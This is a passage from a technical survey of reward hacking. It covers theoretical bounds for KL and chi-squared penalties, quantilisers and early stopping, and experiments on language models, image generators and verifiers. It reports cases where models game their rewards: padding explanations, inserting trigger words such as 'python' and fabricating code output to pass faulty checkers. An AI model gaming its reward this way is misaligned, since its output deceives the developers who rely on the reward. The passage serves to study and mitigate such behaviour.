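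A designer can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, and a verifier that gives a reward of either 0 or 1 never produces them. Capping has a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would lose its incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

### A guarantee based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* derives a guarantee from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them.

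Those weights form the policy's occupancy measure μ(s, a), which is the discounted visit count from the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The chi-squared divergence between the trained policy's occupancy measure μ_π and the reference policy's μ_ρ is

χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_ρ(s, a) − 1.

The paper proves that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ² ),

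where each gain is the improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain is (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 at a divergence of 1. At a divergence of 4 it is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the same proxy gain no longer rules out a loss.

To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call them P (proxy) and T (true). The error P − rT has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². When the agent moves from the reference to the new policy, the mean error changes by the sum of (P − rT)(μ_π − μ_ρ) over all states and actions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sizes of its two factors, caps this change at √(1 − r²) × √χ². This change also equals the proxy gain minus r times the true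 gain, so rearranging gives the bound.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation and obtained a tighter bound:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

For the same two cases, this gives 0.8 and about −0.24. The improvement is large in the first case because a proxy gain of 1 requires a divergence of at least 1. A policy that achieves this gain with a divergence of exactly 1 has shifted its visits in direct proportion to the proxy reward, so the correlation fixes the true gain at 0.8.

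In the 1,000-output example the correlation is about 0.82. The table applies both bounds to three policies: picking at random from the top 10%, picking from the top 1%, and the policy that maximises the bound in *Correlated Proxies*. All figures are in the example's original units, in which the reference policy earns 0.45.

| Policy | χ² | Guaranteed by *Correlated Proxies* | Guaranteed by Liu, Sun and Zheng | Actual true reward |
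|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 9.0 | 2.46 | 3.13 | 4.50 |
| Best under the first bound | 11.7 | 2.83 | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Top 1% | 99.0 | about 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chi-squared penalty achieves 3.73 here, more than twice what the best KL penalty can achieve. The theory sets the strength of the chi-squared penalty at √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward.

The designer has to know r, though. *Correlated Proxies* shows that r is at least 1 − ε if the proxy is a reward model whose mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most ε times the variance of the true reward. Measuring that error requires true rewards for a sample of outputs, and the sample can miss the outputs that the proxy misjudges. In the example, a designer who checks 100 random outputs has about a 37% chance of seeing none of them. The proxy then agrees perfectly with the true reward on the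 sample, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the formula sets the penalty to zero.

Even with the right r, the bound may be useless. For every r strictly between 0 and 1, *Correlated Proxies* constructs cases in which some policy beats the reference on both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. Maximising the bound then avoids reward hacking but does not guarantee improvement. The guarantee also excludes every policy that visits a state-action pair the reference never visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that the correlation does not constrain the reward there, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad.

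### What finite variance contributes

One paper proves that a KL penalty can fail completely, and the other proves that a chi-squared penalty gives a guarantee. The two results are compatible because the guarantee assumes that both rewards have finite variance under the reference policy. Without finite variance, the correlation between the rewards is undefined.

This table shows the effect when the agent repeats the earlier trick with different tails for the proxy reward's distribution. In each row, the agent raises the chance of a proxy reward above t = 1,000,000 to one in a million, which adds at least about 1 to the mean reward.

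| Chance of exceeding t under the reference | Variance | KL divergence | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t^1.5 | Infinite | 0.000006 | 0.001 |
| 1/t² | Infinite | 0.000013 | 1 |
| 1/t³ | Finite | 0.000027 | 1,000,000 |

All three tails are heavy, and the KL divergence is negligible for each. The chi-squared divergence divides by the reference probability, so it becomes very large once extreme scores are rare enough for the variance to be finite. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the mean of any quantity by more than that quantity's standard deviation times √χ². A limit on KL divergence gives a comparable guarantee only if the tails are light, a much stronger requirement than finite variance. The chi-squared penalty also fails for the slowest-falling tail in the table.

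Kwa and colleagues note that their result also holds for KL divergence between occupancy measures. Switching from action distributions to occupancy measures therefore does not fix the KL penalty when errors are heavy-tailed, though it does address a different weakness.

### Long tasks

Designers usually apply the penalty to the agent's choice of action in each state, because they can compute it directly from the two policies. But over a long task, tiny changes in those choices can lead the agent to very different states.

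*Correlated Proxies* demonstrates this with four states. The proxy and true rewards are both 1 in the first state and both −1 in the second, and the agent can't leave either. In the third, the true reward is 1 and the proxy reward is −1, and these values are swapped in the fourth. The agent can move from the third state to the fourth but not back.

In one example, the correlation is 0.8 and the discount factor is 0.999, so roughly the next 1,000 steps matter. The reference policy spends 5% of its discounted time in the third state and 5% in the fourth, and it leaves the third state with a probability of 0.1% per step. A new policy leaves the third state with a probability of 0.2% per step, so it spends 3.3% of its discounted time there and 6.7% in the fourth. Its average proxy reward is 0.033 higher than the reference policy's, and its average true reward is 0.033 lower.

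The average KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only about 0.000013 per step. The penalty would outweigh the gain in proxy reward only if β were above about 2,600, and a horizon ten times as long would require β to be about ten times as large. The agent incurs a penalty for a slightly higher chance of leaving and collects the proxy reward on every step afterwards.

The chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is about 0.011, and it doesn't shrink as the horizon grows. At the strength the theory prescribes, the penalty is 0.6 × √0.011, or about 0.063, which is more than the 0.033 gained. *Correlated Proxies* proves that for almost any penalty computed from action probabilities, however the designer scales it, there is a task in which a policy improves the penalised score but lowers the true reward.

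Language models that write a single answer are an exception. If the whole answer counts as one action, the divergence between action distributions equals the divergence between occupancy measures, for both KL and chi-squared. If each token counts as an action, the two are still equal for KL, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They are unlikely to be equal when a model holds a conversation or uses tools, because the replies it receives are partly random.

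### Quantilisers

In the 1,000-output example, picking at random from the top 10% did better than either penalty. A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), works this way. According to MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), the agent ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to each action's probability under that distribution. The distribution might describe how likely a person is to take each action.

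No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. So if the hidden harm from each action is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution. That limit is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

In the 1,000-output example, the hidden cost is the amount by which the proxy overrates an output, and it averages 0.1 under random choice. With q = 0.1, the expected overrating is at most 0.1/0.1 = 1. The mean proxy reward is 5.5, so the true reward must be at least 4.5, and it is in fact exactly 4.5. A designer who knew only the proxy scores and the average error could have chosen q = 0.1, because no other value guarantees a higher true reward. The average error was a poor guide to what the best policy would do, but it is enough here because the quantiliser limits how much the agent can concentrate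 on the worst errors.

The guarantee is stronger than the one based on correlation because it assumes more, namely that the proxy never underrates anything. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extended the bound to cases where the true reward may exceed the proxy by up to c:

true reward ≥ mean proxy reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q,

where k is the average overrating, less any underrating, under the trusted distribution. With k = 0.1, q = 0.1 and c = 1, the guarantee in the example falls from 4.5 to −4.5. The average can now hide large errors, since overrating in one place cancels underrating in another. If the true reward can exceed the proxy without limit, the quantiliser has no guarantee at all, and Carey shows that only plain imitation of the demonstrations does.

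Carey also trained quantilisers on human demonstrations of three tasks with faulty rewards: a car that had to climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In all three, the quantilisers earned more true reward than agents trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy. They clearly beat imitation only for the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The guarantee applied only to the pinball game. The quantilisers learned from a limited number of recorded games and only approximated the ideal selection.

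According to MIRI, Taylor identified two weaknesses: the result depends heavily on the trusted distribution, and ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated decisions. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10^10 times as likely, so the limit on expected harm becomes meaningless. Choosing a whole policy at once avoids this problem. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* takes this approach, extending quantilisation to tasks with many steps and an unknown penalty in the reward.

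### Stopping before the true reward can fall

A designer can also limit optimisation by stopping training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule from the geometry of occupancy measures. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid with flat faces, and policies that never randomise sit at its corners. Each reward function defines a direction, and a policy's return depends on how far it lies in that direction.

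Training on the proxy starts inside the solid and moves roughly in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it follows the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. The true reward may fall from then on. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward is more likely to fall the longer training continues.

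Suppose the proxy points straight up and the true reward points 45 degrees to the right of it. The path rises until it meets a sloping ceiling, then follows the ceiling up and to the left at 30 degrees above the horizontal. Each unit of movement along the ceiling adds 0.5 to the proxy reward and subtracts about 0.26 from the true reward. If the ceiling sloped at 60 degrees instead, each unit would add 0.87 to the proxy reward and 0.26 to the true reward.

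The rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. With θ = 45 degrees and a length of 1, the threshold is 0.71, so training stops at the first ceiling and continues along the second. If the gains shrink steadily as training proceeds, which holds for the steepest route and approximately for most algorithms, training stops at the point on the path with the best worst-case true reward.

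To see how often the problem arises, the researchers generated small gridworlds, trees and random environments with pairs of reward functions. They increased the optimisation pressure by gradually weakening an entropy bonus or by making a randomised policy favour high-value actions more strongly. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and the stopping rule prevented the fall every time.

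The rule also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. If the true reward in the example had pointed 45 degrees to the left, following the first ceiling would have added 0.97 per unit, but the rule would still have stopped there because it can't distinguish the two cases. On average, the rule lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. It lost less when the proxy was close to the true reward.

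The designer also has to supply θ, either by estimating it from the data used to learn the reward or by having experts evaluate some behaviour directly. Overestimating θ only makes training stop sooner than necessary, but underestimating it removes the guarantee, and in the worst case the true reward falls as far as it would have without the rule.

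## Experiments on penalties for leaving a reference policy

The guarantees for reference penalties depend on quantities a designer rarely knows, such as the correlation between proxy and true reward. Experimenters can avoid this problem by supplying the true reward themselves and tracking it during training. Gao and colleagues did this for language models in 2022, and many later experiments copy their design.

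### True reward as a function of distance

A gold model with 6 billion weights stood in for human judges. The researchers used it to score pairs of answers to the same prompt, and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score.

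They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Two curves fit the results:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Gains increase with α, and the decline starts earlier when β is larger. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples, and the gain is gone by d = 4, which would take about 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment up to n = 60,000.

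The curves describe averages, and results for single prompts are much noisier. When the prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

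Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, while β fell smoothly as the size grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but four passes over the same 2,000 did not improve it at all, as would be expected if the error came from sampling. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a new law that accounts for the amount of preference data. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

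Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Pan and colleagues had found that larger agents hacked some hand-written rewards more. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, so their result is weak evidence against that pattern.

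If the proxy's error were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. It fell instead, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their fitted curve also implies that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh labels, should add βd ln k to the final gold score if α and β stay the same and the rounds' distances sum to d. Gao and colleagues left that prediction for others to test.

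### The KL penalty as early stopping

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of a KL penalty. Stronger penalties made training settle closer to the starting policy, but runs at every strength followed the same curve of gold score against divergence.

As the theory predicts, the penalised runs reached higher proxy scores at a given divergence, but with no measurable gain in gold score.

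A penalty can still be useful, because stopping near the peak is much better than going far past it. But for a designer who can't see the gold score, choosing the strength of the penalty is no easier than choosing the step at which to stop. The designer also can't assume that a divergence that was safe for one method is safe for another, because reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise.

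Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy, which indirectly slows the policy's drift from its starting point. This indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with newer models. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the scores of a 14-billion-parameter judge, and used a much larger model as the gold judge. The policies showed similar reward hacking at all four penalty weights tested, from 0.001 to 0.1. A strong enough penalty would hold any policy at its starting point, so these weights were presumably too weak for such an unreliable judge. In *When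 Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where the reward was the model's own confidence, a penalty weight of 0.005 only moderately slowed the collapse of a small model.

Ackermann and colleagues, whose gradient penalty beat a KL penalty in their own tests, note that some recent training recipes omit the KL penalty.

### A penalty built into the loss

Some methods train a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. They start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π*(y) = ρ(y)e^(R(y)/β)/Z, and solve it for the reward:

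R(y) = β ln( π*(y) / ρ(y) ) + β ln Z.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the unknown Z cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore minimises the average of

−ln σ( β ln( π(w)/ρ(w) ) − β ln( π(l)/ρ(l) ) ),

where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one. The policy's log-ratio acts as an implicit reward, and β still stands for the strength of the KL penalty.

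Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace −ln σ with other functions. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

Overoptimisation appeared with all three methods. As the penalty weakened and the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, even though this experiment involved no reinforcement learning.

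The smallest models drifted furthest from the reference policy and got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the size of the reward model mattered much more than the size of the policy. In DPO, one network is both the policy and the reward model, which may be why its size matters here.

The built-in penalty is also weaker than it looks, because the loss uses log-ratios only for answers that appear in the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely under the reference policy. One judge prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody rates the third. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever the policy gives the first two answers equal probability. Each could have probability one half, or each could have probability one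 in a million, with the rest on the unrated answer. The DPO loss is the same for both policies, whereas an ordinary KL penalty would be about ln 3 ≈ 1.1 for the second. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods put substantial probability on sequences missing from the data.

They also tested a penalty on length, which DPO is known to exploit. The penalty changed how the win rate varied with divergence but did not prevent the decline, and may have worsened it. At small divergences, the model with the penalty did worse than the one without it.

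Length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and under tighter KL limits. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL limit relies more on simple features. If so, a strong reference penalty may steer the policy towards simple exploits such as padding, much as weight decay can favour an exploit that needs only small weights.

### Penalising only the doubtful images

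A penalty on every output also holds back outputs that the proxy scores correctly. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, tried to avoid this when training an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They gave each image a doubt score, which is the share of the batch that it beats on the proxy reward minus the average share that it beats on two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% and 30% on the other two gets a doubt score of 0.70. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest doubt scores, about 10% of the total.

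It also replaces the reference policy with the current policy whenever the divergence exceeds a threshold or enough steps have passed, and it gives more credit to good images that differ from the others made for the same prompt.

One proxy measured the accuracy of the text in an image, as read by a program, and another scored composition, such as the number and position of objects. The table compares these with HPSv3, a model of human preferences that GARDO does not use in training. The two comparison runs leave out a step in GRPO that can magnify trivial differences in reward.

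| Method | Text accuracy | HPSv3 after text training | Composition score | HPSv3 after composition training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO got nearly all the proxy reward of unpenalised training and lost much less image quality. But on HPSv3 the ordinary KL penalty did better in both tasks, and after composition training GARDO scored lower than the untrained generator. Without the credit for variety, its score there was only 8.61, so the selective penalty and the moving reference do not account for the whole result. He and colleagues also report scores from two other reward models, but these are not independent evidence because GARDO uses the same models to pick out doubtful images.

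A counting test shows the drawback of a uniform penalty more clearly. The researchers trained the generator on prompts asking for one to nine objects, then tested it on prompts asking for ten. The original generator produced the correct number 1% of the time. Training with a KL penalty of 0.04 raised this to 9%, compared with 28% without a penalty and 38% with GARDO. The penalty limited improvement by keeping the generator close to the reference policy, which rarely produced ten objects.

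Like an ensemble, the selective penalty gives no protection when all the reward models overrate the same kind of image.

### Penalties on actions and on visited states

*Correlated Proxies* describes the most direct test of the theory, which favours a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures over a KL penalty on actions. The test covered five tasks, each with its own reference policy.

- **Traffic.** This is the merging task of Pan and colleagues, in which an agent can raise the average speed by stopping on the slip road. The reference imitates a standard model of human driving.
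- **Glucose.** The agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin. The agent can therefore gain by giving too little, which leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The reference imitates a conventional controller.
- **Pandemic.** The agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. The reference imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used.
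- **Tomatoes.** This is the gridworld in which one cell makes every plant look watered. The reference is an agent trained on the true reward, with 10% of its actions made random.
- **Chatbot.** The proxy is a reward model with 70 million weights, and one with 8 billion supplies the true reward. The reference is a language model trained on example answers.

Nobody can calculate the occupancy measures exactly in tasks this large, so the researchers estimated their ratio. They ran both policies and trained a discriminator network to tell which policy had produced each state-action pair. The network's output approximates the log of the ratio. For the chi-squared penalty, the algorithm deducts an amount that grows exponentially with this output.

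The table gives the median true reward over five runs. The penalised columns use the best strength for each penalty.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
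| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Unpenalised training ended far below the reference in every task. In glucose control, the KL penalty on actions prevented this drop but brought no improvement over the reference, while the occupancy penalty achieved most of the available gain. Slightly smaller doses barely change the distribution of actions, yet over time they lead to very different glucose levels. The theory predicts this weakness of action penalties in long tasks.

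The choice of divergence hardly mattered in that task, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9. It mattered more for the tomatoes, where KL on occupancy scored only about 7. For the chatbot, where penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same, the medians differed little, but chi-squared was more consistent. When a language model compared the answers with those of the reference policy, the chi-squared runs won 52% to 54% of the time. Four of the five KL runs did similarly well, and the fifth fell to 12% because of reward hacking.

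### Choosing the strength and the reference

The researchers picked the best strength for each penalty by looking at the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that a designer can't do this in practice. The choice of strength matters a great deal for the chatbot, where the KL penalty beat the reference policy at only two of nine strengths. With that penalty, the true reward was 16.81 at a strength of 0.025 and 12.73 at 0.008. The chi-squared penalty beat the reference at five of the nine strengths, so its strength can be chosen less precisely. In glucose control, the KL penalty on actions didn't beat the reference at any of the 14 strengths, so better tuning alone would probably not have been enough.

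In the traffic, glucose and tomato experiments, the chi-squared penalty worked best at a strength of 0.2 standard deviations of the proxy reward. The theoretical formula, √(1 − r²) standard deviations, gives that value only when the correlation r is about 0.98. The formula's upper limit is one standard deviation. At that strength, in theory, any policy with a better penalised score than the reference policy has at least as high a true reward. In glucose control, however, training at that strength led to a true reward of −113.3, well below the reference policy's. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for the practical algorithm, perhaps because the discriminator is inexact or training fails to find a good policy.

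Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original algorithm gave the discriminator too few updates, so it underestimated how unusual some states were, and the agent still visited states that the reference never reached. They greatly reduced these visits by adding more updates. They also trained agents on a tighter bound of their own and chose r by the worst-case reward, which a designer can calculate without knowing the true reward. They chose values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Their agents' worst-case rewards were better than the original method's, and their true rewards were broadly competitive.

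All of these experiments also used a good reference policy. The tomato policy had learned from the true reward, which a designer would not normally have, and the glucose controller used settings tuned by the simulator's designers. The experiments did not test how much protection the penalty gives when the reference policy is poor.

### Long tasks and conversations

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether a suitable penalty strength exists. In four gridworlds, they trained a safe reference policy, a policy that hacked the proxy and a policy that learned from the true reward. They then looked for any strength of occupancy penalty that would give the true-reward policy the highest penalised score.

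A made-up case shows how every penalty strength can fail to select the good policy. Suppose the reference policy has a proxy reward of 0, the good policy has a proxy reward of 2 at a divergence of 4, and the hacking policy has a proxy reward of 10 at a divergence of 5. The good policy beats the reference only if the penalty strength is below 0.5, but it beats the hacking policy only if the strength is above 8.

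When the policies were more likely to choose actions with higher estimated value, a suitable penalty strength existed in all ten runs of the absent supervisor task and in no runs of the other three tasks, including tomato watering. When the policies chose the action with the highest estimated value nearly every time, the share of runs with a suitable strength ranged from 0% to 60%, depending on the task and the divergence. Chi-squared did no better than KL overall in the first case and only somewhat better in the second.

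This test covers only three fixed policies, and a penalised agent might find a fourth that improves on the reference without matching the best one. In *Correlated Proxies*, the occupancy penalty raised the true reward for tomato watering well above that of the reference policy. But that reference was a good policy with some random actions added, whereas Opryshko and colleagues trained theirs in a version of the task without the bucket.

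Opryshko and colleagues' alternative uses no reference policy. When the agent meets a surprising reward, the algorithm trains one copy of the agent with the new experience and one without it. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. This performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. The method needs initial data free of reward hacking, and for the tomato task it also needed a model of the environment that tracked which plants were really watered. They say it would not prevent reward hacking in CoastRunners if the agent had already learned to value the targets.

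For language models, the closest evidence comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), which describes training a model over whole conversations with simulated users. Reward hacking persisted, and some exploits, such as putting several questions in one message, were the same as in training on single replies. The experiment did not compare reference penalties. *Correlated Proxies* recommends occupancy penalties for language models that hold conversations or use tools, but it tested language models only on single answers.

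## Experiments with automatically checked answers and code

For mathematics and programming, developers of language models often replace the reward model with a verifier, which compares a final answer with an answer key, or runs a program against unit tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This removes the errors that come from training a network on human judgements, but the verifier is still a proxy. It can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). If the only test of a sorting program is a list already in order, a program that returns its input unchanged will pass. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2".

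Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models used as judges mostly err by accepting incorrect ones. Cai and colleagues measured a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives for a rule-based checker on a set of competition problems. A language model doing the same job had a false-positive rate of 33.6%. Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

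### Four answers to one question

Most of these experiments use GRPO, which measures each answer against the others in its group by its group-relative advantage:

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows four possible groups of four answers. An "accepted error" is a false positive.

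| Answers in the group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted error, two rejected errors | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Accepted error, three rejected errors | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, then −0.58 each |
| Accepted error, rejected correct answer, two rejected errors | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, then −0.58 each |
| Three correct answers, accepted error | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 for all |

In the first group, training reinforces the error as much as the correct answer. In the second, the error receives all the reinforcement, and in the third the correct answer also becomes less likely. The fourth group provides no training signal, because all its answers receive the same reward. Training therefore makes a false positive more likely only if the model produces it and the verifier rejects another answer in the same group.

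### Errors at random

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, whatever the answer looks like. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − a − b.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the gap J is 0.7 instead of 1. The reward is still higher on average for correct answers, so training should be slower but move in the same direction. At J = 0 the reward carries no information. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2025 study by Lv and colleagues in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on competition problems with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with no flips. However, a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, which this calculation does not predict.

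A reference penalty makes random errors more harmful. Under the best policy for a KL penalty of strength β, the odds of a correct answer are the reference odds multiplied by e^(J/β). If the reference policy is right 20% of the time and β is 0.2, an exact verifier raises accuracy to 97%, but a verifier with J = 0.4 raises it only to 65%. Longer training would not close that gap. In one study in the review, El Mansouri and colleagues combined random flips with a KL penalty and a fixed training budget, and accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Some of that loss may have come from leaving out GRPO's usual limit on update size.

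### Errors the model can trigger

A model can learn to trigger verifier errors that depend on what it writes, but not errors that occur at random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with an exact verifier and added one fault at a time. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

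| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | OLMo3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

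Gupta and Joshi write that the "python" fault drove accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. In the original experiment, these are the final scores of two separate runs, 85.6% with the exact verifier and 0.6% with the fault. The faulty run started at about 20%, so training with the fault removed the model's modest initial ability and prevented a large gain.

The two keywords had different effects because the models changed their answers in different ways to include them. The models earned the "Certainly" reward by putting the word at the start and then working through the problem as before. Once nearly every answer earned a reward, the models had no differences within each group to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising. The models earned the "python" reward by writing something that looked like code and making up its output.

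When Egashira and colleagues gave the "python" reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. The Qwen run began to collapse, then recovered after about step 100. At 50%, the models did not exploit the fault. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs with the keyword would have under an exact verifier. That quantity does not depend on how often the faulty verifier rewards the keyword, so it can't explain the change. A likelier explanation is that honest calculation can't beat a made-up answer that is always rewarded, but it can beat one with an average reward of 0.5 once the model is right more than half the time.

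Conditional advantage helps explain which phrases are dangerous. Egashira and colleagues ran 51 more experiments with OLMo3, each using a different three-word phrase as the trigger, and illustrated four of them.

| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
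| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

With the first phrase, the model learned to repeat the prompt, which contained those words, and never answered. The second phrase was about as poor an indicator of correctness but rarer, and the model used it less as it learned to do the sums. This agrees with Shang and colleagues' theoretical result that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs do little harm for a time. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the other models had no effect on it.

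The verifier's overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. A verifier that accepted only near misses that were too high, or only those that were too low, let through fewer wrong answers than one that accepted both, but led to worse results.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in a task where they could compute the true reward of every attempt. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a language model has to explain the decision by naming the features that determined it. One checker tested only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so it could not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when only three mattered. The checker's reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731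 to 0.667. Training on the true reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871. A second checker tested only whether the model stated the right decision, which it nearly always did, and 137 of the 150 training steps provided no signal.

### Leaky tests for code

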